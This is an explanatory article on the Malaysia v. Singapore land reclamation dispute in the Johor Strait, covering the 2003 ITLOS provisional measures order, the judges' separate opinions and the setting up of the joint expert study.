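# The court-ordered expert study in the Johor Strait land reclamation dispute

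## The reclamation works and the dispute up to August 2003

The land reclamation case, formally *Malaysia v. Singapore*, concerned land that Singapore was building in the Johor Strait, which separates the two countries. Malaysia first protested in January 2002. In July 2003 it began an arbitration under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), and in September it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg, to stop the works until the arbitrators could decide. On 8 October 2003 ITLOS declined to stop the works but ordered the two governments to set up a group of independent experts to determine within a year how the works were affecting the strait. The experts reported unanimously, and the governments settled in April 2005.

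Before Malaysia went to arbitration, the two governments argued for about eighteen months, largely over who held studies of the strait and who had to show them first.

### Two sites in a narrow strait

Singapore is a small island republic off the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. The Straits of Johor curve around its western, northern and eastern sides, separating it from the Malaysian state of Johor. In its written Response to ITLOS, Singapore (2003) gave its population as about four million and its land area as 680 square kilometres, which reclamation had increased from 580 about thirty years earlier.

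For most of that time Malaysia had no complaint. Jasni, Alatas and Syed Abdullah (2015), in *Penghakiman Tribunal Antarabangsa untuk Undang-Undang Laut (ITLOS) dalam Isu Penambakan Wilayah*, explain that the earlier works were mostly on Singapore's southern coast, away from Malaysia. Malaysian officials began to pay attention when reclamation moved into the Johor Strait and close to the sea boundary. Two projects at opposite ends of the strait became the subject of the case. The figures below are from Singapore.

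| | Pulau Tekong and Pulau Ubin | Tuas View Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Eastern end of the strait | Western end of the strait |
| Planned new land | 3,310 hectares | 1,908 hectares |
| Plans first public | 1991 | 1999 |
| Start of work | 9 November 2000 | June 2000 |
| Contracts by September 2003 | About S$1,758 million | About S$4,000 million |
| First Malaysian protest | 30 April 2002 | 28 January 2002 |

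Pulau Tekong (*pulau* is Malay for island) sits close to the Malaysian shore, beside two stretches of water that mattered to the dispute. Kuala Johor is the mouth of the Johor river, and ships bound for Malaysia's Johor Port pass through its fairway. Calder Harbour lies between Tekong and the Malaysian headland of Tanjung Pengelih, an area with ferry landings and a naval jetty. Singapore divided its works at Tekong and neighbouring Pulau Ubin into Areas A, B, C, D and Y. Area D, across the water from Tanjung Pengelih, worried Malaysia most. Malaysia's concerns were partly about trade. It hoped to become a regional shipping hub and feared, according to Down To Earth's *Knotty issue*, that a narrower sea lane would obstruct ships heading for its Johor ports.

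The first dispute at Tuas, in the west, was over a maritime boundary. In 1979 Malaysia published a small-scale chart of the territorial sea and continental shelf that it claimed. Three of the chart's numbered turning points, 19, 20 and 21, form a thin triangle whose tip, Point 20, lies in waters that Singapore regards as its own. Singapore rejected the claim in February 1980 and repeatedly after that. In 1995 the two states agreed on precise coordinates for their boundary in the strait, but that line stops 136 metres from Point 21, just short of the triangle. Singapore argued that Malaysia would not have accepted that end point if it had meant to keep Point 20. At the talks of August 2003, Malaysia answered only that its 1979 lines followed the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf and customary law. By then Singapore had already reclaimed the area at Point 20. Its lawyers gave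 two dates for this work in their September 2003 pleading, 23 months earlier in one paragraph and the year 2000 in another.

### From seabed to dry land

Contractors begin reclamation by dredging soft mud from a trench along the line of the future shore, so that the edge will have a firm footing. They then enclose the area with either a bund (a long bank of sand) or sheet piles (interlocking panels driven into the seabed to form a wall). Silt screens hang in the water to keep muddy runoff from drifting away. Dredgers and barges then bring sand to infill the enclosed area until the surface stands above the tide. Finally, the contractors face the outer edge with a revetment, a slope of stones that absorbs the waves and holds the new coastline in place.

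The order of construction matters because the outer edge of a reclamation causes most of its effect on currents. Once a wall closes off part of a channel, the tide has to go around it, whether the space behind holds water or sand. By September 2003, temporary sheet piles had surrounded most of Area D for over a year, and Singapore described most of the remaining work at Tekong as infilling. Stopping the infilling at that point would not have widened the channel. But sheet piles are far easier to remove than a platform of sand behind a stone slope, so each month of infilling made the new coastline harder to undo.

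The effect on currents follows from simple arithmetic. The volume of water passing through a channel each second, Q, equals the area of its cross-section, A, times the mean speed of the water, v:

Q = A × v

If reclamation removed, for example, a fifth of a channel's cross-section and the same tide still had to pass, the mean speed would rise by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The drag of the water on the seabed grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it would rise by more than half (1.25² ≈ 1.56). In real channels the increases are somewhat smaller, because friction holds back part of the flow, some of the water finds another route, and erosion deepens the bed, restoring some of the lost area.

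Engineers call that erosion scour. Fast water lifts sand and mud from the bed, which can undermine jetty piles or erode a shoreline. The material settles where the current slows, so one stretch of a strait can erode while another silts up. Dredging and infilling also release plumes of fine particles that block the light seagrass needs and can smother fish feeding and spawning grounds. Stronger currents make it harder for small boats to hold a course or come alongside. A vertical wall of sheet piles also reflects waves back across the water, and Malaysia alleged that waves from Area D were damaging installations at Tanjung Pengelih. Currents change as soon as the wall goes up, but the seabed may take decades to adjust, so finding little damage in an early survey does not rule out more later.

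### Protests and requests for particulars

In a diplomatic Note of 28 January 2002, Malaysia made only a territorial complaint, alleging that Singapore was building inside Malaysian waters at Tuas. It first raised physical effects in a Note of 2 April, when it urged Singapore not to injure its neighbour's interests. In another Note on 30 April, Malaysia extended the complaint to Tekong, objected to the narrowing of Kuala Johor, and alleged that the works had already caused "serious environmental degradation", with more sediment and erosion, weaker flushing of the strait, changed flooding and harm to marine life. In July 2002 it demanded that Singapore restore the area to its original state.

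Singapore replied several times by asking for the facts behind these statements. Malaysia was by then gathering studies. Delft Hydraulics, a Dutch research institute, dated its report 16 August 2002, and Malaysia's Department of Irrigation and Drainage produced a coastal study that September. Reviewers assessed a hydraulic model of the strait in April 2003, and consultants from the national university, Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia (UKM), completed an environmental assessment in May. Singapore received all four documents on 4 July 2003, together with Malaysia's notice of arbitration.

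The studies made Malaysia's fears more specific. They predicted harder berthing at the naval and ferry jetties near Tekong, congestion in narrower channels, and faster currents that could trouble small vessels. But the Delft engineers thought the Kuala Johor fairway would still have ample room for two-way traffic by the largest ships that could then use the Panama Canal, and the head of the marine department at Johor Port told them that he foresaw no navigation problems. Singapore's lawyers picked out those passages, so they are hardly a fair sample. But Malaysia itself had written in its Statement of Claim that the four reports did "not purport to be definitive".

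### Who withheld what

Both governments told ITLOS that the other had refused to engage, and participants in the case continued the argument in the academic literature. Koh and Lin (2006), in *The Land Reclamation Case*, write that Singapore repeatedly asked for details, that Malaysia promised them at the level of prime ministers and foreign ministers, and that nothing came for more than a year. Tommy Koh was Singapore's agent, its official representative in the case. Sharifah Mastura Syed Abdullah, who wrote the Malaysian article with two others, appeared before ITLOS as Malaysia's principal expert (ITLOS, *Minutes of Public Sittings*, 2003).

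Malaysia said it had repeatedly asked for an urgent meeting of senior officials and that Singapore had refused. ITLOS judge Chandrasekhara Rao (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Chandrasekhara Rao*, quotes Singapore's reply, which Malaysia found objectionable, that a meeting would be useful only if Malaysia could "provide new facts or arguments to prove its contentions". In Malaysia's view, this made Singapore the judge of Malaysia's complaint. Malaysia wrote in its Statement of Claim that "Singapore refuses even to discuss the issues at stake".

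The dates support part of each side's account. The Delft report was more than ten months old when Malaysia handed it over, which is hard to reconcile with the urgency of Malaysia's protests. But Singapore had studies too, including a hydraulic model study from the planning of the Tekong works, and Malaysia received the first Singaporean papers only on 17 July 2003, after the arbitration had begun. Singapore said it had been waiting for particulars so that it could tell which documents were relevant. That explanation is weak, because Malaysia's complaint of April 2002 was about sediment, erosion and flow, and the hydraulic study was plainly relevant to it. Chandrasekhara Rao, who joined in the order refusing Malaysia's request to halt the works, thought it would have been "more prudent" for Singapore to accept the meeting.

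### The talks of 13 and 14 August 2003

Officials finally met in Singapore on 13 and 14 August. The Singaporean side gave long presentations on both projects, answered questions and asked its own about the Malaysian studies. It also showed monitoring results that it said matched its predictions from before construction. When the Malaysians objected that all the monitoring was on Singapore's side of the boundary, Singapore offered to extend it into Malaysian waters. It proposed a second meeting, hosted by Malaysia, and technical working groups to go through the data. The heads of delegation exchanged warm letters afterwards, and on 21 August Koh sent three more technical reports.

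The good mood ended the following day, when Malaysia said in a Note that it would make one further attempt at consultation only if Singapore postponed the works, "in particular around Pulau Tekong". The Malaysian foreign ministry wrote that no meaningful negotiation could take place while Singapore was "proceeding with all speed to complete the reclamation works". In the same Note, Malaysia suggested a joint study of changes to the seabed, which was narrower than the study ITLOS ordered in October.

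Singapore replied on 2 September that it would not stop the works, because its studies showed no significant effect on Malaysia. It promised that if Malaysia produced compelling evidence of harm, it would re-examine the works and suspend them if necessary. Jasni and colleagues complain that this reply took more than a week and that Singapore stepped up the work at Tekong in the meantime. Singapore later denied before ITLOS that it had accelerated the work.

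The talks broke down over who should carry the risk while the facts were uncertain. If Malaysia was right, continuing the works would do more damage and complete more of the new coastline. Stopping them would lose Singapore's government and contractors tens of millions of dollars, by Singapore's own estimate, which they could not recover from anyone even if Singapore turned out to be right. Exchanging more documents could have narrowed the scientific disagreement, but neither side would accept the risk of waiting. Malaysia applied to ITLOS on 5 September, the filing date in ITLOS's *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor*; Koh and Lin, like Jasni and colleagues, give 4 September.

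### One dispute, two tribunals

Malaysia accepted that a state may reclaim land in its own waters. Apart from the boundary claim at Point 20, its case rested on duties that UNCLOS attaches to activities at sea:

- Article 123: states bordering an enclosed or semi-enclosed sea should cooperate, including in protecting its environment.
- Article 194: states must prevent, reduce and control marine pollution, and must not let activities under their control cause pollution damage to other states.
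- Article 204: states must monitor the risks and effects of pollution, and keep watch on activities that they permit.
- Article 205: states must publish the results of that monitoring.
- Article 206: states with reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes from a planned activity must assess its effects and report the results.

Article 206 leaves the first judgment about "reasonable grounds" to the state that wants to build. Singapore relied on this, arguing that its own studies had found no serious effects and that it therefore had not owed Malaysia notice or consultation.

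A state that joins UNCLOS accepts in advance that another member can take it to a binding procedure over most disputes about the treaty. It may declare which court or tribunal it prefers. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore had done so, so the treaty required arbitration before a five-member panel under Annex VII. Each side names one arbitrator, and the two governments try to agree on the other three. Before arbitration, article 283 requires the parties to exchange views about settling the dispute, and Singapore would argue that Malaysia had skipped this step.

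Appointing an arbitral panel of this kind can take up to 104 days. The parties have 60 days from the notice of arbitration to agree on its members, then two weeks in which either may ask the President of ITLOS to fill the empty seats, and the President has 30 days to do so. In the meantime, a state might suffer serious harm with no arbitrators to turn to. Article 290 of UNCLOS fills this gap by providing for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect rights or the marine environment until a dispute is decided.

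Paragraph 1 of the article sets out the ordinary power. A court or tribunal that considers it has jurisdiction *prima facie*, meaning on a first look and without a final ruling, may order whatever measures it finds appropriate to preserve the rights of either party or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

Paragraph 5 covers the period before the arbitrators are in place. The parties may agree on any court to hear a request for interim measures, and if they fail to agree within two weeks, the request can go to ITLOS. To order measures, ITLOS must find that the future arbitral tribunal would *prima facie* have jurisdiction and that the situation is urgent enough to require measures at this stage. Under its rules, ITLOS may order measures different from those the applicant requested. Once the arbitrators are in place, they can change, cancel or confirm the measures.

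Urgency is the hardest of these tests to define, because it depends on the period in which the harm must be likely to occur. ITLOS had held in 2001, in a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over the MOX nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, that the harmful action must be likely before the arbitral tribunal is constituted. Singapore took this literally and counted the days remaining. Chandrasekhara Rao applied a slightly broader test, asking whether irreparable prejudice or serious harm might occur before the arbitrators had "had occasion to deal with the matter". On either reading, ITLOS could act only until the panel was complete. On 9 September, four days after Malaysia's application, Singapore asked the President to fill the three empty seats, which gave ITLOS until 9 October at the latest.

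## The order of 8 October 2003

ITLOS heard the two governments on 25, 26 and 27 September and issued its order on 8 October, one day before the deadline for completing the arbitral panel. Every vote was unanimous. No regular judge was Malaysian or Singaporean, so each government could choose a judge *ad hoc*. Malaysia chose Kamal Hossain and Singapore chose Bernard Oxman, according to ITLOS's *Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore*.

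The judges voted unanimously, but they disagreed a good deal about what ITLOS should order. Nine explained their votes separately. Some of them thought ITLOS had ordered too much, and two would have stopped the infilling of Area D.

### Singapore's objections to the case

Singapore gave two reasons why the arbitrators would have no jurisdiction over Malaysia's claim. First, it said that Malaysia had filed the claim on 4 July without the exchange of views that article 283 requires. Second, article 281 holds states to any peaceful means of settlement they have agreed to try, and Singapore argued that the two governments had begun such a process by meeting in August.

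ITLOS rejected both objections, largely by citing its own earlier orders. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999, it had held that a state need not continue with the treaty's voluntary procedures once it concludes that the possibilities of settlement are exhausted. It had applied the same principle to exchanges of views in the *MOX Plant* case. Malaysia had concluded by July 2003 that the possibilities of settlement were exhausted. The August talks took place after Malaysia had begun the arbitration, and it attended them on the understanding that they did not affect its claim.

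Article 283 would mean very little if a state's own opinion that talks were hopeless always satisfied it. Chandrasekhara Rao therefore also asked whether Malaysia had reached that conclusion in bad faith or on irrelevant grounds, and found that it had not. *Separate Opinion of Judge Ndiaye* (2003) is more critical of Singapore, whose "persistent refusal" to examine Malaysia's claims had, in the judge's view, encouraged Malaysia to go to court.

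The only real disagreement on this point came from Jesus (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Jesus*. He agreed that article 283 obliges states only to exchange views about a procedure, not to negotiate. But he thought that where two states have bound themselves to negotiate first, both must accept that the talks have failed, and neither can leave on its own assessment while a settlement is still possible. His rule would have helped Singapore only if the two states had bound themselves in this way to the August talks.

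### One day to go

Singapore also argued that ITLOS had no reason to act, because the arbitral panel was due by 9 October and little could go wrong before then. ITLOS rejected this argument (paragraphs 66 to 69). Article 290 allows it to act only before the panel exists, but does not limit its measures to that period. ITLOS held that urgency must be judged over the whole period before the arbitrators can change, cancel or confirm the measures.

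This reading is more practical because five newly appointed arbitrators would not yet have rules of procedure, a timetable or a hearing date. Koh, Singapore's agent, told CNN two weeks later that the panel had come into being on 9 October, but that the two governments would not decide until November whether it should start work or wait for the experts (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Professor Tommy Koh's interview with CNN's Atika Shubert* (2003)).

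A longer period did not prove Malaysia's case, because Malaysia still had to show what might go wrong during those weeks or months. Chandrasekhara Rao noted that the only argument for urgency in Malaysia's written request was that the panel would be slow to start. He found no reason to expect much delay.

### No measures at Tuas

At the western site, Malaysia's case for interim measures depended on its claim to Point 20, and ITLOS rejected it in paragraphs 70 to 73. It held that a claim to an area of territorial sea does not by itself justify interim measures, and that Malaysia's evidence showed neither urgency nor a risk of irreversible damage to the rights it claimed before the arbitrators considered them. Singapore had already reclaimed the area, and Malaysia had not asked any court to intervene during the work.

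ITLOS did not decide who owned Point 20. In *Opinion individuelle de M. le Juge Cot*, Cot (2003) agreed that Malaysia had shown no likely harm in the west, but added that this did not prejudge the territorial claim. The refusal was also narrower than it looks, because ITLOS went on to order a study of the effects of Singapore's land reclamation generally, in wording that does not exclude Tuas.

### Promises on the record

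For Tekong, ITLOS began with what Singapore had promised. Between paragraphs 76 and 88 it placed a series of commitments on record:

- Singapore would give Malaysia information about the works, let it comment on them and negotiate about what remained (76 to 78). Malaysia had said it would accept these assurances if ITLOS made them part of the formal record.
- Singapore had not accelerated the works and was not doing so (80).
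- If Malaysia could point to a "specific and unlawful adverse effect" and the evidence was compelling, Singapore would seriously re-examine the works and consider the necessary steps, including a suspension (85).
- The two states would have a joint study carried out on terms of reference that they would agree (86).
- Singapore would take no irreversible action to build the stone revetment around Area D until the joint study was complete, which should take no more than a year (87).

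The promise about the revetment required little of Singapore, whose lawyers had told ITLOS at the hearing that no work on that revetment would begin until 2008. Malaysia wanted a promise that would have made an immediate difference, namely that Singapore would leave Area D unfilled until the arbitrators had decided the case. Malaysia told the judges that this would "significantly" reduce its concerns, but Singapore declined to make the promise.

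The record therefore had a gap at the place that worried Malaysia most. Paragraph 90 partly covers it. ITLOS wrote there that neither state should create a situation that could not be remedied or, in particular, frustrate the purpose of the study. Singapore would have found it hard to reconcile that paragraph with filling Area D so quickly that the experts could no longer usefully recommend a different shape. But ITLOS did not specify what rate or amount of infilling would go too far.

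### From missing evidence to a duty to cooperate

ITLOS took the central step in its reasoning from its MOX Plant order, where it had held that the duty to cooperate is a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution and gives rise to rights that interim measures can protect. On that basis, Malaysia could lose a legal right simply because Singapore made decisions about a shared strait without involving it, so Malaysia did not have to prove that the works were already killing seagrass or undermining a jetty.

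ITLOS noted that Singapore had not assessed the effects of its works on waters under Malaysia's jurisdiction (95), and concluded that adverse effects on the marine environment "cannot be excluded" (96). Lucky (2003) likewise wrote in *Opinion individuelle de M. le Juge Lucky* that Singapore's studies had dealt exclusively with its own sector. ITLOS also found that the parties had not cooperated enough before July 2003 but had made useful commitments by the end of the hearing, and that it was urgent to build on these (98). Given the possible effects of the works, "prudence and caution" required the two states to set up ways to exchange information, assess the risks and deal with them (99).

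"Cannot be excluded" is a low standard that almost any large construction project in a narrow strait would meet. Chandrasekhara Rao applied a stricter test, requiring a "reasonable possibility" of irreparable or serious harm before the arbitrators could act, and thought Malaysia had not met it.

But ITLOS used the low standard only to justify an investigation, and it seems about right for that purpose. If nobody has studied one side of a strait, a court cannot know whether harm there is likely, and requiring proof of likely harm before ordering a study would leave that side unstudied. Malaysia had wanted ITLOS to go further and put the burden of proof on the state doing the building. Singapore replied that the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious environmental harm, did not apply when its studies had found no foreseeable serious harm.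 ITLOS accepted neither argument and did not mention the principle by name. The phrase "prudence and caution", which it had also used in the MOX Plant order, allowed it to act on the uncertainty without ruling on who had to resolve it.

### The binding terms

In paragraph 101 ITLOS recalled its power to order measures other than those Malaysia had requested, and it used that power extensively. In paragraph 106 it ordered Malaysia and Singapore to cooperate, and to start consultations immediately in order to:

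- set up promptly a group of independent experts to study the effects of the reclamation, on terms of reference that the two states would agree. The experts were to determine those effects within one year of the order and propose, as appropriate, measures to deal with any adverse ones;
- have the same group prepare, as soon as possible, an interim report on infilling in Area D;
- exchange information about the works regularly, and assess their risks or effects;
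- carry out the commitments on record, and avoid any action incompatible with them;
- consult, without prejudice to their positions in the arbitration, with a view to a prompt agreement on temporary measures for Area D. These could include "suspension or adjustment" of the infilling.

ITLOS also directed Singapore not to conduct its reclamation in ways that might cause irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment, and to take particular account of the experts' reports. Each state had to submit an initial report on compliance to ITLOS and the arbitral tribunal by 9 January 2004, unless the arbitrators decided otherwise. Each would pay its own costs.

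The term on temporary measures contains an unusual test. The two governments had to ask whether infilling Area D before the study of that area was complete would prejudice Singapore's ability to carry out the commitments in paragraphs 85 to 87, not whether it would harm Malaysia. Singapore had promised to reconsider the works if the evidence was compelling, but that promise would be worth little if Area D had by then become solid ground that was too expensive to remove. The test suited the engineering, since infilling mattered mainly because it made the new coastline harder to change.

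| Malaysia's request | ITLOS's response |
|---|---|
| Suspend the works near the boundary, specifically around Tekong and Tuas | No measures at Tuas. No suspension at Tekong, but a duty to consult on temporary measures for Area D |
| Provide full information about the works | Regular exchange of information between both states |
| Give Malaysia a full opportunity to comment | Singapore's assurance placed on record, and both states to assess risks or effects |
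| Negotiate about remaining issues | Singapore's assurance placed on record, with a duty on both states to consult |

### What ITLOS left to the two governments

ITLOS left the two governments to appoint the experts and write the terms of reference. It did not fix the number of experts or provide a way to break a deadlock over their appointment. It set a fixed deadline for the full study but required findings on Area D, where delay mattered most, only "as soon as possible".

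At a press conference on 9 October, a reporter asked whether anything in the order prevented either side from delaying an agreement. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, replied that there was "no specific provision", and that international tribunals have to rely on the parties to comply in good faith. Mah Bow Tan, Singapore's national development minister, added that both countries would have to take the words "as soon as possible" seriously. Both answers are in the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Press Conference by Foreign Minister Prof S Jayakumar* (2003).

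ITLOS also did not make the experts' findings binding. The experts were to determine the effects of the works and propose measures, but neither government had to accept the proposals. Singapore did have to take the findings into account in conducting the works, and it had committed to re-examining them if there was compelling evidence of harm. If the case went on, the arbitrators would probably find it difficult to disregard a report from experts whom both sides had appointed.

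*Joint Declaration of Judges ad hoc Hossain and Oxman* (Hossain and Oxman, 2003) gives the clearest explanation of this design. The two judges, whom the opposing governments had chosen, wrote that the situation most urgently required a joint process for dealing with the parties' most immediate concerns. They considered two parts of this process especially important: a shared base of information and evaluation that could "command the confidence of both parties", and the duty to consult about temporary measures at Area D.

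Hossain and Oxman started from the principle that a state's right to use its own waters is "broad but not unlimited", because the state must have due regard to the rights of other states and to the marine environment. They thought both governments were trying to apply that principle, since Malaysia accepted the importance of reclamation and claimed no veto over it, and Singapore offered specific commitments to meet Malaysia's concerns. Both men already sat on the arbitral panel, and they added that their votes did not prejudge anything the panel might have to decide, including its own jurisdiction.

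Their declaration is short but important because each judge accepted a point that helped the other side, when the government that chose him could have expected him to stress the points that helped its own. The text they both signed treats suspension at Area D as a real possibility, as Malaysia wanted, but accepts a study in place of an immediate halt, which favoured Singapore.

### Was anything urgent?

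Much of the criticism of the order came from judges who had voted for it. In *Declaration of Judge Anderson*, Anderson (2003) found the urgency described in paragraph 98 "less than self-evident". He wrote that interim measures are an exception and that the applicant has to show they are needed. A court must judge urgency as of the date of its order, so this court had to take into account everything Singapore had promised by 8 October. Since courts presume that states act in good faith, he could not see what binding measures would add.

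In *Declaration of President Nelson*, Nelson (2003) had similar doubts about the order. He worried that if ITLOS prescribed what Singapore had already pledged to do, it might suggest that it did not trust the pledge. He cited the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French plan to divert water. The arbitrators held that Spain could not dismiss a French assurance as an insufficient guarantee, because the law does not presume bad faith.

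Anderson would have preferred ITLOS to follow the *Great Belt* case. In 1991 Finland asked the International Court of Justice to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would block the passage of tall oil rigs. The court noted Denmark's assurances, encouraged the two states to negotiate and prescribed no measures. Anderson also warned that restating a promise in slightly different words could cause confusion about what the obligation was.

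The wording of the order gives that warning some support. Singapore had promised to respond to a "specific and unlawful adverse effect", but the experts were to propose ways of dealing with any adverse effects, whether unlawful or not. A current that made it harder to berth a ferry, for example, might be adverse but not unlawful. It would fall within the experts' mandate, but Singapore could still argue that its promise did not apply.

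Good faith is a weaker argument against the order than Nelson and Anderson suggest, because it does not settle who evaluates the evidence. Singapore could keep its promise to act on compelling evidence and still find every Malaysian study unconvincing, as it had so far. Lucky asked who decides if Malaysia says that the works infringe its rights and Singapore says that they do not. The presumption of good faith rules out cheating, but two honest governments can still interpret the same hydraulic model differently. The order at least gave both governments evidence that neither had produced alone.

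The judges disagreed about what ITLOS had found on urgency. Chandrasekhara Rao, whose analysis Anderson endorsed, took the order to mean that Malaysia had failed to prove that a halt was urgent, even around Tekong. Cot thought that the east was different from Tuas, that harm to Malaysia's rights in the east was possible or probable, and that the condition of urgency was met. Lucky also considered the risk at Tekong sufficiently established, but he required a very high probability of serious harm and then relied on evidence that suggested only a possibility of it.

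The text allows these different readings because ITLOS expressly found no urgency for Tuas but made no express finding on urgency for Area D. It said that cooperation was urgent without explaining what Malaysia would lose if cooperation came a few months later. The record contained a stronger reason. Infilling was continuing, Singapore had refused to pause it, and the promise to reconsider the works lost value as the sand went in. ITLOS came close to giving that reason in its terms on Area D. If it had done so in paragraph 98, Anderson would have had less to object to.

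### A recorded bargain

Judge Chandrasekhara Rao thought that ITLOS had added very little of its own. He wrote that the measures "emanate from the assurances given by Singapore" and from the parties' agreement on a joint study. He also read the order as accepting Singapore's basic position that any suspension should follow an objective study, and that corrective measures should depend on proof of the harm that Malaysia alleged. Jayakumar told reporters that the order "does no more than reflect" Singapore's assurances, and cited the judge in support.

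Singapore had already offered a large part of what the order required, including information and negotiation, which it had been offering since July. Its claim about the study was weaker. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal* (2003) described the experts' study as something Singapore had agreed to before the case reached ITLOS. But on 2 September Singapore had accepted only a joint study of changes to the shape of the seabed. The study in the order covered the effects of the reclamation in general, and the experts were also to propose remedies.

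ITLOS also required an early report on Area D and consultation on temporary measures there, which could include a halt to infilling. Singapore had offered neither in the assurances that Chandrasekhara Rao listed, and it had just refused to promise a halt. He presented the early report as a response to Malaysia's special concerns, which suggests that even on his account ITLOS was doing more than recording an agreement.

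The order mostly recorded a bargain between Malaysia and Singapore. Malaysia had said it would accept Singapore's assurances if they became part of the judicial record, so recording them helped make the bargain possible. The order also turned the assurances from statements by Singapore's lawyers into binding obligations, with a date for reporting on compliance. The drawback was that ITLOS gave little guidance on the law. It did not decide whether Singapore should have assessed the effects in Malaysian waters before starting work, which was among the most important legal questions in Malaysia's claim.

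### Work went on

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, stated the political objection to reporters on the evening of 8 October: "If they continue with their work, it will be too late" (The Star, *PM*, 2003). He said the reclamation might do permanent damage before a final decision.

Cot and Lucky put that objection in legal terms. Cot would have suspended the infilling of Area D until the results of the study were known. He did not accept that Singapore could simply take the sand out again, because the fill went down to a depth of 15 metres and had to be firm enough to support buildings tens of metres high. He thought Singapore already had a duty to wait, both because of its own commitments and because parties to a case must not make the dispute worse while it is pending.

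Lucky wanted a shorter pause, with infilling stopped until a joint body had been set up and had reported, within three months, on whether the works would seriously damage the environment or interfere with Malaysia's rights of navigation. His proposal would have given Singapore a strong reason to help the experts start quickly. Under the actual order, Singapore could continue infilling while the early report was outstanding, unless the two governments agreed otherwise or the infilling breached the direction about serious harm.

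Mah denied that continuing the work would settle the matter in advance. He said that reclamation ended only when the stone revetment was in place, and that until then Singapore could still reshape everything it had built. He gave the example of Chek Jawa, a stretch of shore on Pulau Ubin where Singapore had changed its plans after learning what reclamation would do to it. The comparison is not close, because the government had only dropped plans at Chek Jawa, whereas at Area D it would have to remove sand from a site it had already started to fill. Singapore had told ITLOS that the works were reversible but expensive to reverse, and a government is likely to be less willing to change a coastline as the cost of changing it rises.

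A pause would also have cost money. Cot complained that Singapore had raised this cost without giving even a rough figure. He argued more convincingly that money can be repaid, and a court can more easily compensate a contractor for idle dredgers than restore a strait.

But international law gave Singapore no obvious way to recover those losses if the experts found nothing wrong. Lucky suggested borrowing a rule from some national courts, which make a party seeking an interim order promise to compensate the other side if the order later proves unjustified. He had found no precedent for this in international law. With such a promise from Malaysia, a three-month halt would have been much easier to defend.

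Without an expert study, ITLOS had to weigh thin evidence of immediate harm if the work continued against certain losses if it stopped, so its decision not to impose a halt was defensible. Its failure to set a date for the early report is harder to justify, since that report concerned a single area and only had to address whether infilling there could safely continue.

### How the two governments read the order

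The Singaporean foreign ministry described the result as a victory within hours. Its spokesman said, accurately, that ITLOS had "not granted" Malaysia's application to stop the works. He also said the decision upheld Singapore's position that the works fully complied with international law, but nothing in the order supports that. ITLOS had no power to decide the merits and had just criticised the lack of cooperation before July. Later in the same statement, the spokesman said that Singapore still had to argue the merits before the arbitrators.

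Down To Earth reported that ITLOS had "rejected" Malaysia's plea for a complete suspension. That describes the outcome of the first of Malaysia's four requests reasonably well, but not the outcome of the application as a whole. Singapore had asked ITLOS to reject the whole application and make Malaysia pay the costs, and ITLOS did neither.

Koh was more careful than the spokesman. When his CNN interviewer said that the court had found in Singapore's favour, he explained that this had been an emergency proceeding and only the first round. But he overstated what Malaysia had needed to prove, saying it had to show that Singapore had already done both serious damage to the marine environment and irreparable damage to Malaysia's interests. Article 290 allows measures to *prevent* serious harm, and either kind of harm is enough.

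Jayakumar, by contrast, made one of Singapore's commitments sound firmer than it was. In the text before ITLOS, Singapore committed to "consider" necessary steps if there was compelling evidence of an unlawful effect. He told reporters that Singapore would "certainly" take remedial action in such a case, including a suspension.

The Malaysian reaction was mixed. Malaysiakini's *Stop reclamation pending arbitration, Dr M tells S'pore* (2003) reported Mahathir's demand that Singapore stop, despite a ruling that allowed the work to go ahead. The Star's *Continuing works annoy KL* (2003) described the ruling as more favourable to Malaysia, reporting that ITLOS had told Singapore not to reclaim "in areas" where it might cause irreparable damage. The direction concerned how Singapore carried out the work and put no area off limits.

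Other Malaysian ministers were milder, by Jayakumar's account. He said that the foreign minister, Syed Hamid Albar, and the deputy prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, had both acknowledged that ITLOS had not ordered a suspension. Abdullah would have preferred one, but mainly hoped that the two sides would set up the independent body of experts as soon as possible. Jayakumar said that Singapore had no problem with that, and expected the two countries' agents to be in touch "pretty soon" about names and terms of reference.

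## Setting up and running the study, October 2003 to November 2004

By 13 October 2003, five days after the order, Malaysia's foreign minister had told his officials to contact Singapore and get the expert group started early. The Star's *KL to contact Singapore on expert group* (2003) also reported that Malaysia would ask for documents on the reclamation projects. Singapore's ministers had said they were ready to start at any time. But the two governments did not appoint the experts until January 2004, according to Jasni and colleagues. The experts delivered their final report on 5 November 2004, four weeks after ITLOS's deadline.

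### Four professors and one contractor

Malaysia named Roger Falconer and Christopher Fleming of the United Kingdom. Singapore named Kees d'Angremond of the Netherlands and William Kamphuis of Canada. Yeo (2005), in *Remarks In Parliament By Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo*, described all four as professors of coastal engineering. The group had one co-chair from each side, Falconer and d'Angremond, and no neutral fifth member to break a tie.

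Jayakumar had expected the two sides to agree on the experts, but Koh and Lin write that each government appointed its own two. They do not mention any right to object to the other side's choices.

The terms of reference took several rounds of negotiation. Koh and Lin do not explain what the difficulty was. The two governments agreed on a study of both Pulau Tekong and the Tuas View Extension, according to the preamble to their Settlement Agreement of April 2005, which the arbitrators attached to their award. The ITLOS order had neither named nor excluded Tuas, so Singapore had some room to argue that the experts should leave it out. With Tuas included, Malaysia got an investigation of a site where it had failed to get interim measures. The experts were to study physical effects, which left the ownership of Point 20 to the two governments.

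DHI, a Danish consultancy hired jointly by the governments, did the detailed work for the professors, including field work. It gave them a study that Koh and Lin call "rigorous (and voluminous)", and the professors went through it before submitting their own report.

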